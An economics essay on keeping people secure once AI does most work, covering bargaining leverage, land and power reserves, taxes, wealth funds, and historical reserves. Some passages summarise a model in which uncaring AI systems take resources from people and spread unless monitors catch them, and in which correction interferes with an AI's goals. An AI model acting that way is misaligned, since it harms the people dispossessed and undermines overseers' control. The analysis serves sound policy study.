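Suppose AI can do nearly all human work, so that losing people's labour would reduce the AI side's output by only 5%. Suppose also that people jointly own some of the power stations supplying data centres, and that losing both the labour and the power stations would reduce output by 30%. Independence is then effectively 0.7. In the five-fold example, people could hold out for the fifth of the resources they need, whereas their labour alone would have got them at most a twentieth.

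The bargaining power in that example depends on the 30% share, which is hard to keep. If AI's owners can build replacement power stations in three years, people have leverage for only about that long. Chips are worse, because a fixed stock becomes a small fraction of the total within a few years. A reserved percentage of all new capacity would last longer, but owners might move to a country without the rule. The most durable holding would be something that AI's owners can't copy or move away from. Land near existing transmission lines might qualify for a while, but farmland in general wouldn't, because data centres need so little of it.

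Even where the holding can't be replaced, people need enough to live on while they withhold it. If rent from the power stations pays for their groceries, refusing to renew a lease hurts them almost at once, and a company with cash in the bank could wait for them to give in. People who already have food and electricity can hold out longer, so reserving some resources for their own use would make the power they lease out more useful as leverage.

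### Millions of small holders

Giving each person a separate share of something AI needs isn't enough to give them bargaining power, because the buyer can go to somebody else. Mohseni shows that if any one of several identical groups can supply the input, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal, however much AI depends on that input.

For example, ten towns each have a spare power station, and a data centre needs one of them. The electricity is worth $50 million a year to the data centre and $2 million to a town that uses it for something else. One town asks for $30 million a year, another offers $25 million, a third offers $20 million, and the price keeps falling until it is barely above $2 million. If the ten towns sell through one authority, nobody can undercut it, and it can ask for most of the $50 million.

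Universal basic compute would create billions of small holders. They may do better than the towns on price, because Mohseni's result assumes that one supplier can meet the whole need. If AI companies wanted all the reserved compute, no holder would need to undercut the others, and each would get the market price. But one holder couldn't demand anything beyond that price. In Altman's example, one person's tokens are an eight-billionth of the public's share, so no company would change how it treats its users or workers to get them.

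A single public holder could make such demands. A national compute trust could refuse to lease chips to companies that don't meet its conditions, as long as its members couldn't make private deals. The trust would then have the leverage, so people's influence over AI would depend on their influence over the trust.

Mohseni makes a similar point about proposals to govern AI by controlling chips and data centres, which give leverage to whoever has the control. In his numerical example, 5% of the population controls what AI depends on, and resources are ten times as productive. This group stays above its old standard until independence passes 0.92, even if AI doesn't care about people at all. The rest of the population falls below its old standard much earlier unless AI does care. When independence is 0.5, keeping them at that standard already requires AI to score 0.81 on a scale where 0 means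 that it values only its own goal and 1 means that it values only human welfare. Most of this gap comes from Mohseni's assumptions that the rest have less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. When he gave them the same bargaining power and conflict costs as the 5%, they needed no care from AI at that point.

A public trust might end up in the position of that 5%. Kulveit and colleagues warn of a similar risk when governments redistribute wealth from AI, because people then depend on the government for their income and the government depends less on them. A single holder is therefore better for bargaining with AI companies but riskier for the people it represents. Letting members elect the trust's managers directly would reduce the risk but not remove it.

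### Could people manage without leverage?

People need leverage only if somebody wants what they have and doesn't care what happens to them. An AI system with limited goals, or its owner, may eventually have enough, and would then lose little by leaving some resources to people. Mohseni agrees that this matters. In his model, once AI doesn't need people at all, it must care about them more and more as it becomes more capable, provided that it always has a use for more resources. In the five-fold example, it would need a score of at least 0.76 if all the resources would yield it 10 units of output, 0.97 for 100 units, and 0.997 for 1,000. The scores depend on how he measures the two sides' welfare, so only the trend means much.

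The trend comes from the assumption of unlimited wants. Among the parameter combinations in which AI had high independence and bargaining power and people had a lot to lose, the typical score people needed was 0.98 when the value of AI's output grew with its capability, and 0.51 when it didn't. Human owners may well have limited wants as consumers, since a person can only eat so much. But companies racing each other each want more compute than their rivals, however much they already have.

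Economic growth might also reduce the share of resources people need. If AI made resources a hundred times as productive, people would need only 1% of them, and exchange could work until independence reached 0.99. Mohseni agrees that growth makes people's needs easier to meet, but argues that an AI that does not care about them would still gain by taking the last 1%. He also doubts that technology can keep reducing the land, food and energy a person needs.

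In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, the blogger Matthew Barnett (2024) argues that if the law let AI systems own property and trade, most of those with goals of their own would have no compelling reason to harm people, even if they didn't care about them. He imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips. It would make more of them by earning money and buying wire than by stealing, because stealing would put it at risk of being shut down. But he assumes that this AI is roughly as capable as a human. A commenter replied that a conflict with people would become less and less risky for AI systems over time, while people would have less and less to offer them. In Mohseni's terms, the cost people can impose and AI's dependence on them would both fall towards zero.

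Mohseni grants that if AI can achieve its goals without taking anything from people, people keep their old standard of living even when AI has no use for them. But AI's owners can make people worse off without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy. A reserve like Smith's would prevent that even if people had no bargaining power, as long as the owners obey the law.

Some people would want more than a secure living. Mohseni extends the model to people who also value being able to correct AI when it goes wrong. In that version, AI has to care about people to some degree, even if its wants are limited, because each correction interferes with its goals. A reserve of food and energy would not give people that control.

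The remaining possibility is that AI does care about people, or that its owners do. Mohseni agrees that this would be enough, but worries that it might not last. Suppose AI systems that care about people leave them 20% of the resources and the others leave them nothing. The uncaring systems keep more to grow with, so they'll spread unless they lose at least as much in penalties. If monitors catch half of them and confiscate 30% of what each one holds, they lose 15% on average and still spread. If monitors catch three-quarters, the average loss is 22.5%, and the uncaring systems gradually die out. The arithmetic would be the same for companies that respect a reserve and competitors that cheat on it.

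## Would taxes or public ownership do the job better?

A reserve restricts what owners may do with their land or power. Economists usually prefer letting owners sell to whoever pays most, then taxing some of the income and giving people cash. Korinek and Lockwood explain the theory behind this preference in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* and apply it to an economy where machines do most of the work.

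A company that spends $1 million on chips expects a normal return, meaning just enough profit to make the purchase worthwhile. If the government taxes that return, the company buys fewer chips. Economists call anything a company or landowner earns beyond the normal return "rent." The standard example is income from unimproved land. Nobody had to build the land, so taxing it doesn't reduce the number of acres. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that governments can tax rents heavily without discouraging anything useful, if they can distinguish rents from normal returns.

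They don't discuss reserves, but their reasoning counts against one. A tax on land rent leaves every acre in its most valuable use and still raises money that people can spend on grain, heating or a bus ticket, whereas a farmland reserve can only give them food.

### Paying for 30 bushels

In the invented acre example, grain costs $100 a bushel, and the worker, who earns $1,000, can buy only 10 of the 20 bushels she needs. A reserve of 0.3 acre per person gives her 30 bushels. Without the reserve, 30 bushels would cost $3,000, so she would need a payment of $2,000 on top of her wage. Under the reserve, landowners lose the same $2,000 per person in rent.

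The two match because, either way, 0.3 acre per person grows grain instead of hosting a data centre, and somebody has to cover the difference between what that land could earn and what the worker can pay.

| Data centre's earnings per acre | Worker's wage | Cost of the reserve per person | Payment needed for 30 bushels | Bushels she can buy if the payment stays at $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | 30 |
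| $20,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | 15 |
| $20,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | 20 |

If the data centre's earnings double and wages don't move, both costs rise to $5,000. Under the reserve, the worker still gets 30 bushels for $1,000 without a new law. With the payment, a legislature has to raise it from $2,000 to $5,000, and until it does she can buy only 15 bushels, which isn't enough to live on. The last row shows what happens if her wage doubles too, as it would on Restrepo's reasoning.

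A government could avoid most of these votes by paying out a percentage of land rent. Suppose 100 people live among 100 acres. A 20% tax on rent raises $200,000, or $2,000 each. When rents double, the same tax raises $4,000 each, and a worker whose wage is still $1,000 can buy 25 bushels. That is less than the reserve gives her, but she can live on it. A payment tied to something other than rent may not keep up with prices. Alaska's dividend, which comes from a fund built on oil revenue, fell from a peak of more than $3,200 in 2022 to $1,200 for 2026, according to Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, but grocery prices there did not fall by a similar proportion.

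The two policies also put the cost on different people. If the government reserves 30 of the 100 acres, the owners of those acres lose about $6,700 an acre and the owners of the other 70 lose nothing. The 20% tax costs every owner $2,000 an acre. Compensating the owners of reserved land would be fairer, but then the government would need a tax to pay for it.

The reserve is more wasteful if the government misjudges what people want. Suppose everybody would rather have 20 bushels and spend the rest on heating. With cash, they can do so, and only 20 acres grow grain. With a 30-acre reserve, 10 acres grow grain that nobody needs, although a data centre operator would have paid $100,000 a year for that land, or $1,000 per person. A reserve also makes people depend on particular fields. If blight halves the harvest on the reserved acres, people have 15 bushels each and no money left to buy more,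 while people with $3,000 in cash could buy from farms elsewhere.

The table does not show that cash payments can come too late. Cash works because a landowner will grow grain if people offer as much as a data centre does, but land with a data centre on it can't be farmed the following spring. If a legislature votes for payments only after letting builders cover nearly all the farmland, people will bid against each other for grain from what is left. A reserve keeps farmland available, which is more valuable the harder it is to convert the land back.

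### What would be left to tax

Cash payments need a tax that still raises money when wages shrink. Korinek and Lockwood give a formula for the most that a tax on labour could raise:

maximum revenue as a share of output = s / (1 + e × s)

Here s is labour's share of income and e measures how much less people work when the tax rises. If e is 0.5, a reasonable illustrative value, the tax could raise up to 46% of output when labour's share is 60%. With a labour share of 20%, it could raise at most 18%, less than the roughly 25% that American governments now collect from all taxes. The economy might be much bigger by then, so 18% could be more money than today. That would help a government pay teachers, but it wouldn't help people buy land whose price has grown with the economy.

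Korinek and Lockwood would first shift to taxing consumption. A steady consumption tax falls on everything people spend, whether they earned it, inherited it or made it on shares, and it doesn't penalise saving. But it doesn't apply to money that nobody consumes, so a company that puts all its profits into new data centres pays little consumption tax while it buys land and power. Noah Smith is worried about this kind of bidder.

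They expect this to become the main problem if AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, hold most capital and reinvest nearly everything. A government would then have to tax the capital directly, and taking more now would leave less to grow, as with cutting timber from a growing forest. In their simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4% a year. The tax applies to the AI's whole stock of wealth after its own spending, so it's closer to a 4% wealth tax than to a 4% tax on profits.

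Suppose AI capital worth 100 would grow to 120 in a year. Harvesting 4% of that gives people 4.8 and leaves 115.2, so next year's harvest is 15.2% bigger. Korinek and Lockwood also calculate the rate for people who are less willing to wait for a larger harvest, which is about 11% at this growth rate. People then get 13.2 in the first year, but the harvest grows by only 6.8% a year, and the 4% harvest overtakes it after about 14 years.

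Neither rate can be used to judge whether people could afford food, because the model leaves out land. After a 4% harvest, AI's owners keep 96% to reinvest. If people and AI's owners then spent the same proportion of their money on land, people would get about 4% of it. That could be plenty if farms became very productive, but far too little otherwise.

### Chips, tokens or land

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, would turn to taxing capital sooner. They predict that the owners of compute and robots will end up with nearly all income, but only under full automation. If people remain necessary for some essential tasks, wages keep a lasting share of income, and taxes on capital matter less.

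Although they rank a token tax last, they think taxing AI services this way could at first reduce inequality even more than a general capital tax, because ownership of AI is extremely concentrated. They cite Gini coefficients of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares, on a scale from 0, when everybody has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. The tax's effect on inequality would fade as software's share of income shrank.

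Korinek and Lockwood would put the taxes in a different order. They would tax tokens early, but only when consumers buy them, and would wait to tax compute until AI's owners are absorbing most of the economy's resources, since an earlier tax would discourage building. Growiec and his coauthors measure how equal incomes would be and deliberately leave out how much a tax would slow investment, so the two groups are mostly answering different questions. Someone who thinks too much money is already going into data centres would object less to the early compute tax than Korinek and Lockwood do.

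Both groups like taxing land, as the American writer Henry George did in 1879. Growiec and his coauthors point out that a landowner can't move land abroad to avoid the tax, and that governments could tax energy easily because meters already measure it. But they don't include land or energy in their model, and they expect a tax on either to reduce inequality less reliably than a tax on capital. One reason is that natural resources currently earn less than 5% of income, according to an estimate they cite. In an economy of about $30 trillion, taxing away all of that income and sharing it equally would give each American less than $4,500 a year. Assessors would also have to separate the value of a plot from the value of the building on it.

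Land taxes would raise the most if land, rather than chips, came to limit AI, which is the situation a reserve is meant for. In the invented example, a 20% tax on rent is then enough to feed everyone. This is a good argument for introducing a land tax early, at a low rate.

### Giving people the capital itself

A capital tax and universal basic capital can leave people with the same income. If the state takes half of a data centre's income in tax and distributes it, people receive as much as if they owned half of the data centre. But under a tax the existing owners keep the capital, and Growiec and his coauthors suspect they would move it abroad, understate its value or lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their profits. Shares also rise in value with the capital stock, so nobody has to index them.

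Companies moving abroad are a problem for share schemes too. Growiec and his coauthors discuss a proposal by M. B. Garman, a Berkeley emeritus professor, that would make large firms hand part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Each company's contribution would depend on its domestic sales, so moving its headquarters wouldn't reduce it.

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), an essay for the research group Epoch AI, ranks schemes by how much control over capital they give people. Philanthropy gives none. Under a basic income, people have only their vote, which lets them influence how the state taxes and regulates companies. With a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever a company moves. Universal basic capital gives people the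 shares and votes directly. For the most control, Trammell and Ho imagine giving people equipment with an off switch, so that they could withhold machines as strikers withhold labour. They offer this as an illustration and acknowledge the immense risks. In Mohseni's terms, the switches would raise the cost people can impose if bargaining fails.

The ranking isn't strict. Trammell and Ho say a democratic fund voting as one large shareholder might give people more say than millions of separate holdings, much as the ten towns did better by selling their power through one authority. They also aren't sure that people need control, since transfers like today's pensions might continue without it.

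If control is worth having, people could buy it with their basic income, for example by buying a farm. Trammell and Ho give three reasons for the state to provide capital anyway. People may save too little. Concentrated ownership may be dangerous for everyone, including those who saved carefully. And a state can buy and manage assets more cheaply than millions of small investors can.

Price is another reason for public ownership, at least if the state buys early. When scarce chips kept grain at $5 a bushel, an acre earned $500 a year. If investors want a 5% return, the worker's fifth of an acre cost about $2,000 then. Once the acre earns $10,000 a year, it sells for about $200,000, and her fifth would cost 40 years' wages. If buyers had seen the boom coming, though, they would already have bid up the early price. Korinek and Lockwood list wealth funds and universal basic capital among the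 preparations to make before labour's share of income collapses. They see both as insurance, since the shares would pay little if AI stalled and a lot if it transformed the economy.

### Sanders, OpenAI and Anthropic

The most ambitious current plan is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in mid-2026. According to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*, AI companies with at least $200 million in annual revenue would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their stock into a national fund. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations. The fund would be worth about $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year, or roughly $1,000 for each American. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the fund and could use its shareholder votes to block company decisions they thought harmful.

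A dividend of that size would easily cover what data centres seem likely to add to household bills in the near future. Zhou and colleagues estimated an increase of $16 a month for a Texas household in summer. Even if that increase lasted all year, one person's dividend would cover it for more than five years.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) also proposes a public wealth fund in which every citizen would have a stake, including people with no investments. AI companies would provide some of the initial money, the fund would invest in a range of long-term assets, and citizens would receive the proceeds. According to The Decoder, the company also suggested higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings. OpenAI presented these ideas as a way to start a conversation.

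Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has gone furthest in committing its own shares. In October 2026 it said it would put 5% of them into a new public benefit fund, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The fund could give to non-profits or pay particular groups of people directly, but couldn't use the equity for lobbying or political donations. The fund, the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity and a scheme that matches employees' donations would together put about 20% of the company's shares towards public purposes. Elon Musk, who runs a rival company, recommended giving the shares directly to the public.

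Stockholders still have to approve the 5%, and Anthropic hasn't said who will govern the fund or who will be eligible for money, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. The board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline, but doesn't have to. The company hasn't explained how it will count those rises. If its value grew tenfold, counting every 50% from the original baseline would give 18 steps, worth up to 36% of the company. If each step had to be 50% above the last, there would be only five, worth up to 10%.

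Even a generous pledge from one company comes to little per person when a whole country shares it. Business Today cites a report that Anthropic hopes for a valuation of $2 trillion when it lists its shares. Five per cent of that is $100 billion, and paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $15 a year. Trammell and Ho would presumably count the fund as philanthropy, since Anthropic would own it and the public would have no votes.

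OpenAI already has a comparable arrangement. In September 2025 it said that the non-profit controlling it would receive a stake worth more than $100 billion (Taylor 2025, *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*). The non-profit's first call for grant applications offered $50 million, about 0.05% of that amount.

### Who would be in charge of whom

Bernie Sanders's bill has critics on the left, including the economist Dean Baker, who worries about what the government would do to companies. In *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders’s AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he argues that President Trump already uses federal power to enrich his family and make businesses suppress criticism, and that voters could elect someone like him again.

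Baker also thinks AI is probably a bubble. Nvidia's market value peaked at about 20% of US output, while Microsoft's stayed below 6% in the late-1990s boom. He fears that the fund would transfer more money to billionaires. That objection is stronger against a fund that buys shares, as Smith's would, than against Bernie Sanders's, which would take them without paying. A crash would still cut the dividend from Sanders's fund, but the public would not lose savings.

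Baker doubts that AI will destroy many jobs, but if it did, he would rely on older remedies. Companies would pay corporate tax in non-voting shares, so a 25% tax rate would give the government 25% of the shares. He would also enforce antitrust law, let cheap Chinese AI compete, and lower the threshold for overtime pay from 40 hours a week to 32. His share tax would give the public much the same claim on profits as a wealth fund, without the control he distrusts.

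In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that a government whose fund doubles in value when Nvidia does will want Nvidia to sell more chips. It would have reasons to weaken regulation, tolerate bad uses of AI and suppress competitors. They point to Norway, whose fund holds large stakes in oil companies. They think this hasn't made the companies greener and has made the government slower to act on the climate.

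Non-voting shares wouldn't remove the government's incentive to favour AI companies, because it would still profit when the share price rose. A fund that owned the whole stock market, as Smith suggests, might do better, since its managers would have less reason to favour AI companies over the businesses that buy from them. It would also depend less on guessing who will end up with the money. If Growiec and his coauthors are right that income will flow to the owners of machines, a fund holding only AI developers could miss much of it.

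Sanders and Schneier would use separate policies for revenue and influence. For revenue, they favour a tax on tokens or an excise tax on data centres' energy, which Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed. For influence, they want governments to build public AI models that private ones would have to match. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model that public institutions built using supercomputers powered by renewable energy. They admit that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the best commercial models, so for now it would put little pressure on the companies that make them.

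An energy tax would raise money and have some of the same effect as a reserve, because a data centre that pays tax on its power can't bid as much for it. In the invented example, if the government takes 20% of what data centres earn from land, landowners get only $8,000 an acre from them, and the price of grain falls from $100 to $80 a bushel. The tax on the other 70 acres raises $1,400 a person, which, added to her $1,000 wage, lets the worker buy exactly 30 bushels. But the tax also gives the government a stake in AI's growth, since more data centres mean more revenue. Sanders and Schneier make this objection to a wealth fund, and it applies to their own taxes too, though perhaps less strongly. A reserve doesn't create that stake, because it brings the government no revenue.

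### Why Smith wants both

In his February Noahpinion post, Smith argued that nobody could predict which jobs people would do, how the economy would behave or who would receive the income. A wealth fund protects people if income shifts from workers to owners, while a reserve protects them if land or power prices rise much faster than their incomes. In August, though, he presented redistribution and a reserve as alternatives and didn't claim that people would always need both.

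His account of recent politics gives him reasons not to rely on taxes and cash. Democrats promised to pay for social programmes by taxing billionaires, but the taxes never passed. He also argued that subsidising scarce goods mostly makes them more expensive, as cheap student loans did with college. In the town with 100 megawatts of power, cash payments would likewise mostly raise the price of electricity, at least until somebody built another power station.

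The invented acre suggests another reason to combine a reserve with a fund. A reserve keeps grain cheap only for people who have some money. If AI took all the work and the worker's wage fell to zero, she couldn't buy reserved grain at any price, and farmers would have no reason to grow it. If a fund paid her $1,000 a year, she could again buy thirty bushels at about $33 each. The price would stay the same even if the data centre's earnings doubled, because no data centre could bid for that land. Without the reserve, the fund would have to pay her $3,000 for the same grain, and $6,000 after the data centre's earnings doubled.

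Landowners would bear the rest of the reserve's cost, losing $2,000 a person at first and $5,000 after the doubling. Because that loss wouldn't appear in the government's budget, a reserve could be easier to pass than a tax of the same size. But landowners would notice the loss, and they'd have more to gain from repeal every year.

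## What happened to resources reserved for people in the past?

Governments have reserved land, fish and water for groups who would probably have lost them in an open market. Some of these reserves are more than a century old, long enough to see who ended up with the resource and what the intended holders got from it.

Colonisation made many of those reserves necessary, and Carvalho (2025) thinks its cultural devastation of indigenous societies would be the closest precedent for one possible outcome of AI. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* describes a scenario in which a few companies control most of the economy and elites no longer need other people as workers or soldiers. People also stop learning skills that machines already have, so they become less productive than they were before AI. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but would be catastrophic, and accepts that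 AI might turn out to be much like earlier waves of automation.

The comparison is strongest on how much each side needed the other. The historian Patrick Wolfe, whom Carvalho cites, argued that settlers in places like Australia and North America mainly wanted land, not the labour of the people living on it, so they lost little by removing those people. In Mohseni's bargaining model, the settlers would have very high independence.

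The comparison with Native American history is weaker in other respects. Settlers and governments took land by force and broke treaties, and epidemics had killed much of the Native population, whereas an AI company could price a family out without breaking any law. Congress didn't make all Native Americans citizens until 1924, after they had lost most of their land. People who lose their jobs to AI would already have votes, and might be a majority. The history is therefore poor evidence about whether AI will dispossess anyone, but it is useful evidence about how reserves work.

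### Reservations divided into plots

Many Native American reservations began as land that tribes kept for themselves when they gave up the rest in treaties. Under the General Allotment Act of 1887, the president could divide a reservation into private plots, usually 160 acres for the head of a household and 80 for a single adult. The government declared the remaining land "surplus" and opened it to settlement. Neither the tribes nor their members had to consent, according to the Bureau of Indian Affairs' *History of Indian Land Consolidation*. *Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2020) describes an alliance behind the policy between reformers, who thought private property would assimilate Native Americans, and speculators and politicians, who wanted the land for white settlers.

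At first, the reformers protected the plots by having the government hold them in trust, so the families living there couldn't sell. From 1906, officials could more readily give full title to owners they considered "competent". Owners with full title had to pay property tax, so a family could lose its land through unpaid tax as well as by selling it.

Native Americans held 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million by 1934, according to FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*. The National Library of Medicine's *U.S. subdivides reservation land; sells off surplus* puts the loss slightly lower, at more than 86 million acres. By the usual breakdown, roughly 60 million acres were surplus land or land that tribes ceded, and most of the rest were plots whose owners had received the right to sell. A ban on sale could therefore have saved perhaps a third of the lost land,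 but not the other two-thirds, because the government that was supposed to protect the reserve was giving it away.

Congress ended allotment in 1934 and kept the remaining trust plots in trust indefinitely. This stopped most of the losses but left plots that could be sold next to plots that could not, which let Dippel and his coauthors measure the cost of a ban on sale. They compared neighbouring plots so that soil and terrain would be similar. Because officials might have given full title to the better farmers, the researchers also used the original owner's year of birth. Someone born too late to receive land in the first round had less time to get full title before 1934, for reasons unrelated to farming skill.

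*Property rights land use and economic development* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2023), which reports later results from the same project, found that plots with full title were 13% more likely to have buildings and had 35% more land under cultivation. Dippel and his coauthors had earlier made a rough estimate that full title adds between $973 and $4,765 to the value of an acre.

Research has found evidence that two restrictions make land held in trust for Native Americans less useful to its owners. Owners can't sell the land, so they can't offer it to a bank as security for a loan. They also can't physically divide it, so when an owner dies, all the heirs inherit shares of the same plot. Suppose a 160-acre plot earns $3,200 a year in rent and every owner leaves three heirs. After six generations it has 729 owners, who get about $4.40 each and have to agree on what to do with the land.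 The Department of the Interior reports that some owners' shares of the income are only a few cents.

This has been expensive to undo. In 1983 Congress ordered very small shares to pass to the tribe when their owner died, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that this was an unconstitutional taking without compensation. The government later spent $1.69 billion buying out willing owners of nearly 3 million acres, according to the Department of the Interior's *Three Million Acres of Land Returned to Tribes* (2023). That is about $570 an acre, which suggests even the lower estimate of what full title adds is too high for much of the trust land. About 2.4 million split shares remained when the programme ended in 2022.

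Native families may not have gained from the extra crops and buildings on saleable land. Many of those plots had passed to non-Native owners, and satellite images don't show who earns the income. Land that tribes still own collectively also complicates the case for sale. Overall, people use it about as little as the trust plots, but since 1974 building has increased faster on tribal land than on trust plots, by as much as it has on saleable land. Much of the harm seems to come from splitting an unsaleable plot among ever more heirs, which doesn't happen when a tribe owns the land.

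### Shares that Alaska Natives can't sell

In 1971, the US government settled Alaska Natives' land claims with something closer to universal basic capital, for one group. Congress transferred about 44 million acres and almost $1 billion to new corporations and gave the shares to Alaska Natives who were alive on 18 December 1971. Twelve regional corporations received land or mineral rights. A thirteenth, for people living outside Alaska, received only money. Shareholders couldn't sell their shares for 20 years, according to *Regional Alaska Native Corporations* (2012), a study by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

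The ban on selling shares was due to end in 1991, and Native leaders asked Congress to extend it (*Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations*). A Senate committee worried that many shareholders didn't yet have enough business experience to sell without risking Native ownership of the corporations. Others objected that the government was breaking a promise. The 1971 law had assured shareholders that they could sell at fair value once the ban ended, according to a document in the White House counsel's files at the Reagan Library. Dolan (1988) reported that congressional officials delayed sending the White House the bill to extend the ban because they feared President Reagan would let it lapse. The bill became law in February 1988.

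Since then the ban has had no end date. Under the U.S. Code's *Duration of alienability restrictions*, it lasts until a corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. GAO found in 2012 that none of the 13 regional corporations had lifted it.

The ban on sale has kept the corporations in Native hands, and some have become large businesses. The twelve with land had revenues of almost $8.2 billion in 2010. GAO's figures for their profits work out to about $3,300 per shareholder, though this is not what they paid in dividends. Profits ranged from about $700 per shareholder at Sealaska to nearly $15,000 at the Arctic Slope corporation, which produces oil. The thirteenth corporation, which received cash but no land, has been largely insolvent since 2007. This is weak evidence that land is a safer endowment than cash, because the thirteenth also had a costly dispute with a former chief executive, and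 at least two of the others went bankrupt in their early decades. Several corporations also depend heavily on federal contracts for which they receive special treatment, so the ban on sale doesn't by itself explain their success.

The ban has other drawbacks for shareholders. Investors who dislike how a company is run can usually sell their shares, but shareholders in a Native corporation can only try to vote out the board, as Thomson explains in *Voting Methods Preserve Corporations' Status Quo*. They also can't pledge their shares for a loan, although creditors can't seize the shares either. In some cases, another section of the U.S. Code lets those who lose a vote on lifting the ban make the corporation buy their shares.

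People born after 1971 received no shares. They had to inherit them or wait for existing shareholders to vote to issue more, which may reduce those shareholders' own dividends. By 2012, shareholders of only five of the 13 corporations had voted to issue shares to people born after 1971.

### Fish for villages on the Bering Sea

Large trawlers, many of them based in Seattle, used to catch nearly all the pollock in the Bering Sea. Villages on the Alaskan coast had few boats that could compete. In 1992 federal fishery managers set aside 7.5% of the pollock catch for villages within 50 nautical miles of the coast. Congress later raised this to 10%, and the programme now covers halibut, crab and other species. Some 65 villages with about 27,000 people take part through six non-profit groups.

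The reserve is a percentage of the total catch, so the amount of fish the villages get rises and falls with it. The groups can lease a year's fish to a trawler company, but they can't sell the underlying right.

The groups earned money quickly, leasing out their pollock quotas for roughly $20 million a year in the 1990s, or about $740 per resident. They spent most of it on things like docks, scholarships, investments and loans for fishing gear, instead of sending everyone a cheque.

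Jobs were harder to get. Companies that leased the villages' share of the fish agreed to hire villagers, but often for seasonal work on factory ships far from home. One group, the Coastal Villages Region Fund, opened a salmon plant in the village of Platinum in 2009 to give local fishermen a buyer. The plant lost money, and the group closed it in 2016. A right to 10% of the fish gave villages an income but couldn't make a remote village a profitable place to process them. A public share of compute could similarly give its holders an income without making anyone want to hire them.

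Some groups used the income to buy stakes in the industry. Norton Sound's group bought half of a Seattle trawler company, which gave it profits and some control as well as rent, but also changed its interests. Pollock nets accidentally catch salmon, which families along the Yukon and Kuskokwim rivers rely on for food. Tribal organisations have pressed for stricter limits on this catch, while the village groups have reasons to defend the pollock fleet. Sanders and Schneier's worry about Norway's oil shares applies here on a smaller scale.

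In 1995 the US government gave most of the right to catch halibut off Alaska to individual boat owners and let them sell it. As holders sold or moved away, small villages on the Gulf of Alaska lost much of their quota, and fishery managers later let village organisations buy some. Nobody had cheated the sellers, and many of them may have got a good price, but their neighbours lost a local fishing business, and the next generation had to buy quota to enter the fishery.

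### South Africa's water reserve

Under apartheid in South Africa, rights to water mostly came with land, so white farmers held most of them. The National Water Act of 1998 replaced this system. It requires the government to keep enough water for people's basic needs and to protect rivers and other ecosystems, ahead of all other uses. The Act calls this water the Reserve. Farms, mines and factories compete for licences to use the rest. If the government cuts a farmer's allocation to supply the Reserve, it doesn't have to compensate the farmer for that part of the loss.

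The basic amount for people is 25 litres per person a day. For 62 million people, that is about 0.57 billion cubic metres a year, less than 4% of the roughly 15 billion that the country uses, so reserving it takes little water from other users. The ecological part is much larger, about a fifth of the rivers' average flow in the government's 2004 estimate, and is therefore harder to protect.

South African officials have been slow to apply the water Reserve. They have to work out the Reserve for each river, and for years they relied on preliminary estimates. Farmers already using water lawfully could continue, and the government has made everyone reapply for a licence in only a handful of areas. Sharon Pollard and Derick du Toit found that several rivers flowing towards the Kruger National Park often carried less water than the ecological Reserve required.

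South African law puts people first when it reserves river water, but that water has to reach their taps. In the 2022 census, nearly a tenth of households still had no piped water. A 2023 government audit found that municipalities leaked, lost or failed to bill for about 47% of the water they supplied. Power reserved for homes would likewise not reach those without a grid connection, and reserved farmland would feed people only if there were farmers to work it and shops to sell the food.

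The South African government also has to decide how much water is enough. Its free water policy gives each household 6,000 litres a month, enough for eight people to use 25 litres a day each. Residents of Soweto went to court to get 50 litres a person, but in 2009 the Constitutional Court let Johannesburg keep its policy and declined to set an amount itself. Giving people priority worked fairly well when Cape Town nearly ran out of water in 2018. Officials cut farmers' allocations by about 60% and limited residents to 50 litres a day, and the taps stayed on.

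### Should people be able to sell their share?

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec et al.) proposes barring people from selling universal basic capital, so that ownership doesn't become concentrated again. Altman wants people to be able to resell their compute.

Letting people sell each year's tokens but not the right itself would satisfy both. The Bering Sea villages have done this with fish for more than 30 years, selling each year's fish while keeping the right to next year's. Many Gulf villages, by contrast, permanently lost their halibut quota. Altman hasn't made clear whether people should also be able to sell the right, but his example involves only a year's tokens.

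A long lease can amount to a sale, though. Someone who sells her tokens for the next 50 years has little left, so a government would have to limit how far ahead people can sell.

Growiec and his coauthors don't discuss how a ban on selling would hurt poor people. Suppose a compute right pays $1,000 a year forever, which makes it worth $20,000 to investors who want a 5% return. A tenant who is about to be evicted might sell it to the first buyer who offers $5,000, and would regret it within a few years. But if she can't sell, she could lose her home while owning an asset worth $20,000. A rich holder could avoid this by selling or borrowing against something else.

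Letting people borrow against a year or two of income would help somewhat. At 10% interest, the next two payments would raise about $1,740 today. That might stop an eviction, and her payments would resume in the third year, but it wouldn't be enough to start a business or buy a house.

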